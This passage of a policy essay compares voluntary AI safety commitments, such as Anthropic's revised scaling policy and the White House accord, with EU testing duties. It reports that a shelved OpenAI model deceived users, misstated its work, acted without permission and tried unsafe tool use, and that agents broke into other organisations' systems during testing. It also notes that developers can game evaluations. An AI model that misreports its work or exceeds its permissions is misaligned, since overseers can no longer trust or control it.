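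A company can also change the deadlines in its own policy, even after missing one. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says its first-year review found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. Its reason was sensible, since the extra days had let its staff draw out the model's abilities better, and the Code now uses six months for its own routine updates.

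The same review found that some evaluations had omitted basic methods, such as giving the model several attempts or letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low. Few developers have published such a list of their own failures, and no outsider could have forced Anthropic to publish this one.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to evaluate new models from months to days. The legal duty has not clearly put an end to such short testing periods. Outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after the duty began, although an exemption may have applied.

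Some companies published their safety reports after releasing their models. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card, a short report on the model and its tests, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. Both releases came before Article 55 applied. A signatory now has to give the AI Office at least an interim report by the release date.

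The public may still have to wait, because the Code requires published summaries only under limited conditions, a restriction that CSET criticises. Anthropic promises more disclosure in its voluntary policy, with a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, subject to some redactions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires weaker outside checks before release than the Code does. Outside reviewers must examine a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The reviewers assess the company's reasoning and do not have to test the model. They have 30 days to comment, so they may finish after Anthropic has made its decision. The Code's outside evaluators must test the model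 itself before release.

Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest are more specific than the Code's. An individual reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close relative who works there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also had to approve the choice of reviewers since April 2026.

The biggest difference is who can change the rules. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's voluntary policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. In May 2025, the same month it put one of its security standards into force, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. Outsiders could read about the change but could not prevent it.

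Governments also withdraw rules. New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases before it took effect, and President Trump revoked the federal duty to report red-team results. A developer can drop its own voluntary commitments, but it can only lobby for changes to the law.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic said in its original policy that its system of safety levels required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains this commitment.

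Anthropic's main argument for withdrawing the pledge was that if a careful developer paused while its competitors continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened. It withdrew the pledge because it expected the problem, before the pledge had been seriously tested.

The company also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Slower studies did not settle the matter, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so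 could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic now promises to delay development and release in only two situations, both of which concern highly capable models:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's own protections are not yet as good.

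Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind, although that is when a developer would be most tempted to cut its testing short.

Anthropic's old pledge to pause was less firm than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and they conclude that it is better to be honest about limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but it means accepting that a government could not have relied on the voluntary promise to pause.

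Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. In August 2026, it paused some higher-risk training after its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

The revision also did not change Anthropic's commitment under the Code to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The company could try to define "acceptable" by reference to its competitors, but it would have to explain that definition to the AI Office, which could object.

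### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Seven months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests showed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to offer it in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October.

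The problems appeared in alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its users' intentions. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times misstated what it had or had not done. It also did tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the model fell short, or whether another company would have released it.

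The decision shows that internal testing can change what a company does, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees had doubted in 2024. No regulator is known to have ordered it, but it is not a pure example of voluntary restraint, because Article 55 and the Code already bound OpenAI, and officials in both Brussels and Washington were asking about its agents' break-ins. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have made the same decision without these obligations and inquiries.

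OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. OpenAI also had other models to sell. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, it had added two to the GPT-6 family the week before and said more would come soon. Voluntary restraint would face a harder test if a company's only product were popular with customers but could also help someone make a weapon.

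Withholding a model from release does not remove the risk it poses inside the company. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company wants development to be safe too but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The break-ins that summer happened during testing, so a high bar for release would not have prevented them.

### Why the White House accord is still voluntary

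The day after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a one-page agreement with four layers of oversight:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
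- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives both sets of findings.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce it, because Congress did not pass it as a law and a president's signature on an agreement with companies does not create a legal duty. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. This fits Trump's praise for their "tremendous self-policing", quoted in ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

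The accord is close to the Code on outside assessment but much weaker on what happens after an assessment. The companies promise to fix problems, but none of the accord's four layers commits them to holding a model back until they have done so. Meta refused to sign the Code but signed the accord, so it has now accepted in principle that outsiders should check its controls. This will make it harder for Meta to object to outside testing itself, though it can still object to a regulator enforcing it.

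Parts of the accord may become binding later. Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The promise of an outside audit could become binding sooner in California, which would hold a large developer to that promise if the developer wrote it into its published framework.

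### The case for compulsion

Anthropic's revision is good evidence that competition weakens voluntary promises, because admitting this damaged the company's reputation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Such statements are also convenient, since they excuse a company for not slowing down. A common legal duty removes much of that excuse, because rivals that want to sell in the EU must test too, although it doesn't affect rivals that stay out of the EU.

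Companies also disclose selectively. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. The Future of Life Institute found similar gaps in what developers reported about elicitation. Some of the companies that did not report such testing may have tested thoroughly, but under a purely voluntary system no outsider has the right to see the records and check.

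It is harder to show that some developers would not test at all without a law. A company that skips its tests leaves little evidence for outsiders to find, and every leading American developer had some kind of safety policy before August 2025. The duty probably matters less for these developers than for the next company to cross the threshold, which may have fewer safety staff and less of a reputation to protect.

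### The case against compulsion

One objection to a legal duty is that companies will test to satisfy an inspector instead of looking for danger. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that developers can game evaluations by training a model on the test questions or by choosing convenient tests. Developers can do this under voluntary practice too, but a legal duty gives them an extra reason to.

Article 55 contains no checklist, so the risk comes mainly from the Code's more detailed rules. For example, a company may treat 20 business days as a target even for a test that needs 40. There is little direct evidence so far, because the Commission has not yet decided a case about the quality of a company's tests.

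Another objection is that law changes more slowly than company policy. Anthropic published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last three months of that period. Some of the changes were improvements, such as giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviewers. No legislature could revise a law that often. But Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires testing to reflect the state of the art, so methods can change without an amendment. Only the basic obligation to test changes slowly, which is useful when a company is tempted to stop testing.

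There is little evidence on cost. Anthropic says that it implemented its stricter safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", which suggests that the richest developers can afford a serious programme. Anthropic also warns that this may not hold for the safeguards that more capable models will need. Companies would do much of their safety spending without a law, so a company's total safety budget would overstate what the duty costs.

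Finally, companies might release models later in the EU or not at all. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its main dispute at the time was over using Europeans' data for training, so the case shows that companies will withhold products from the EU, but not that testing rules make them do so.

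CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for different regions, given how much such models cost. But they could still sell the same model in Europe a few months later than elsewhere. If a company used those months to finish its tests, users outside Europe would be relying on the model before it had been properly checked.
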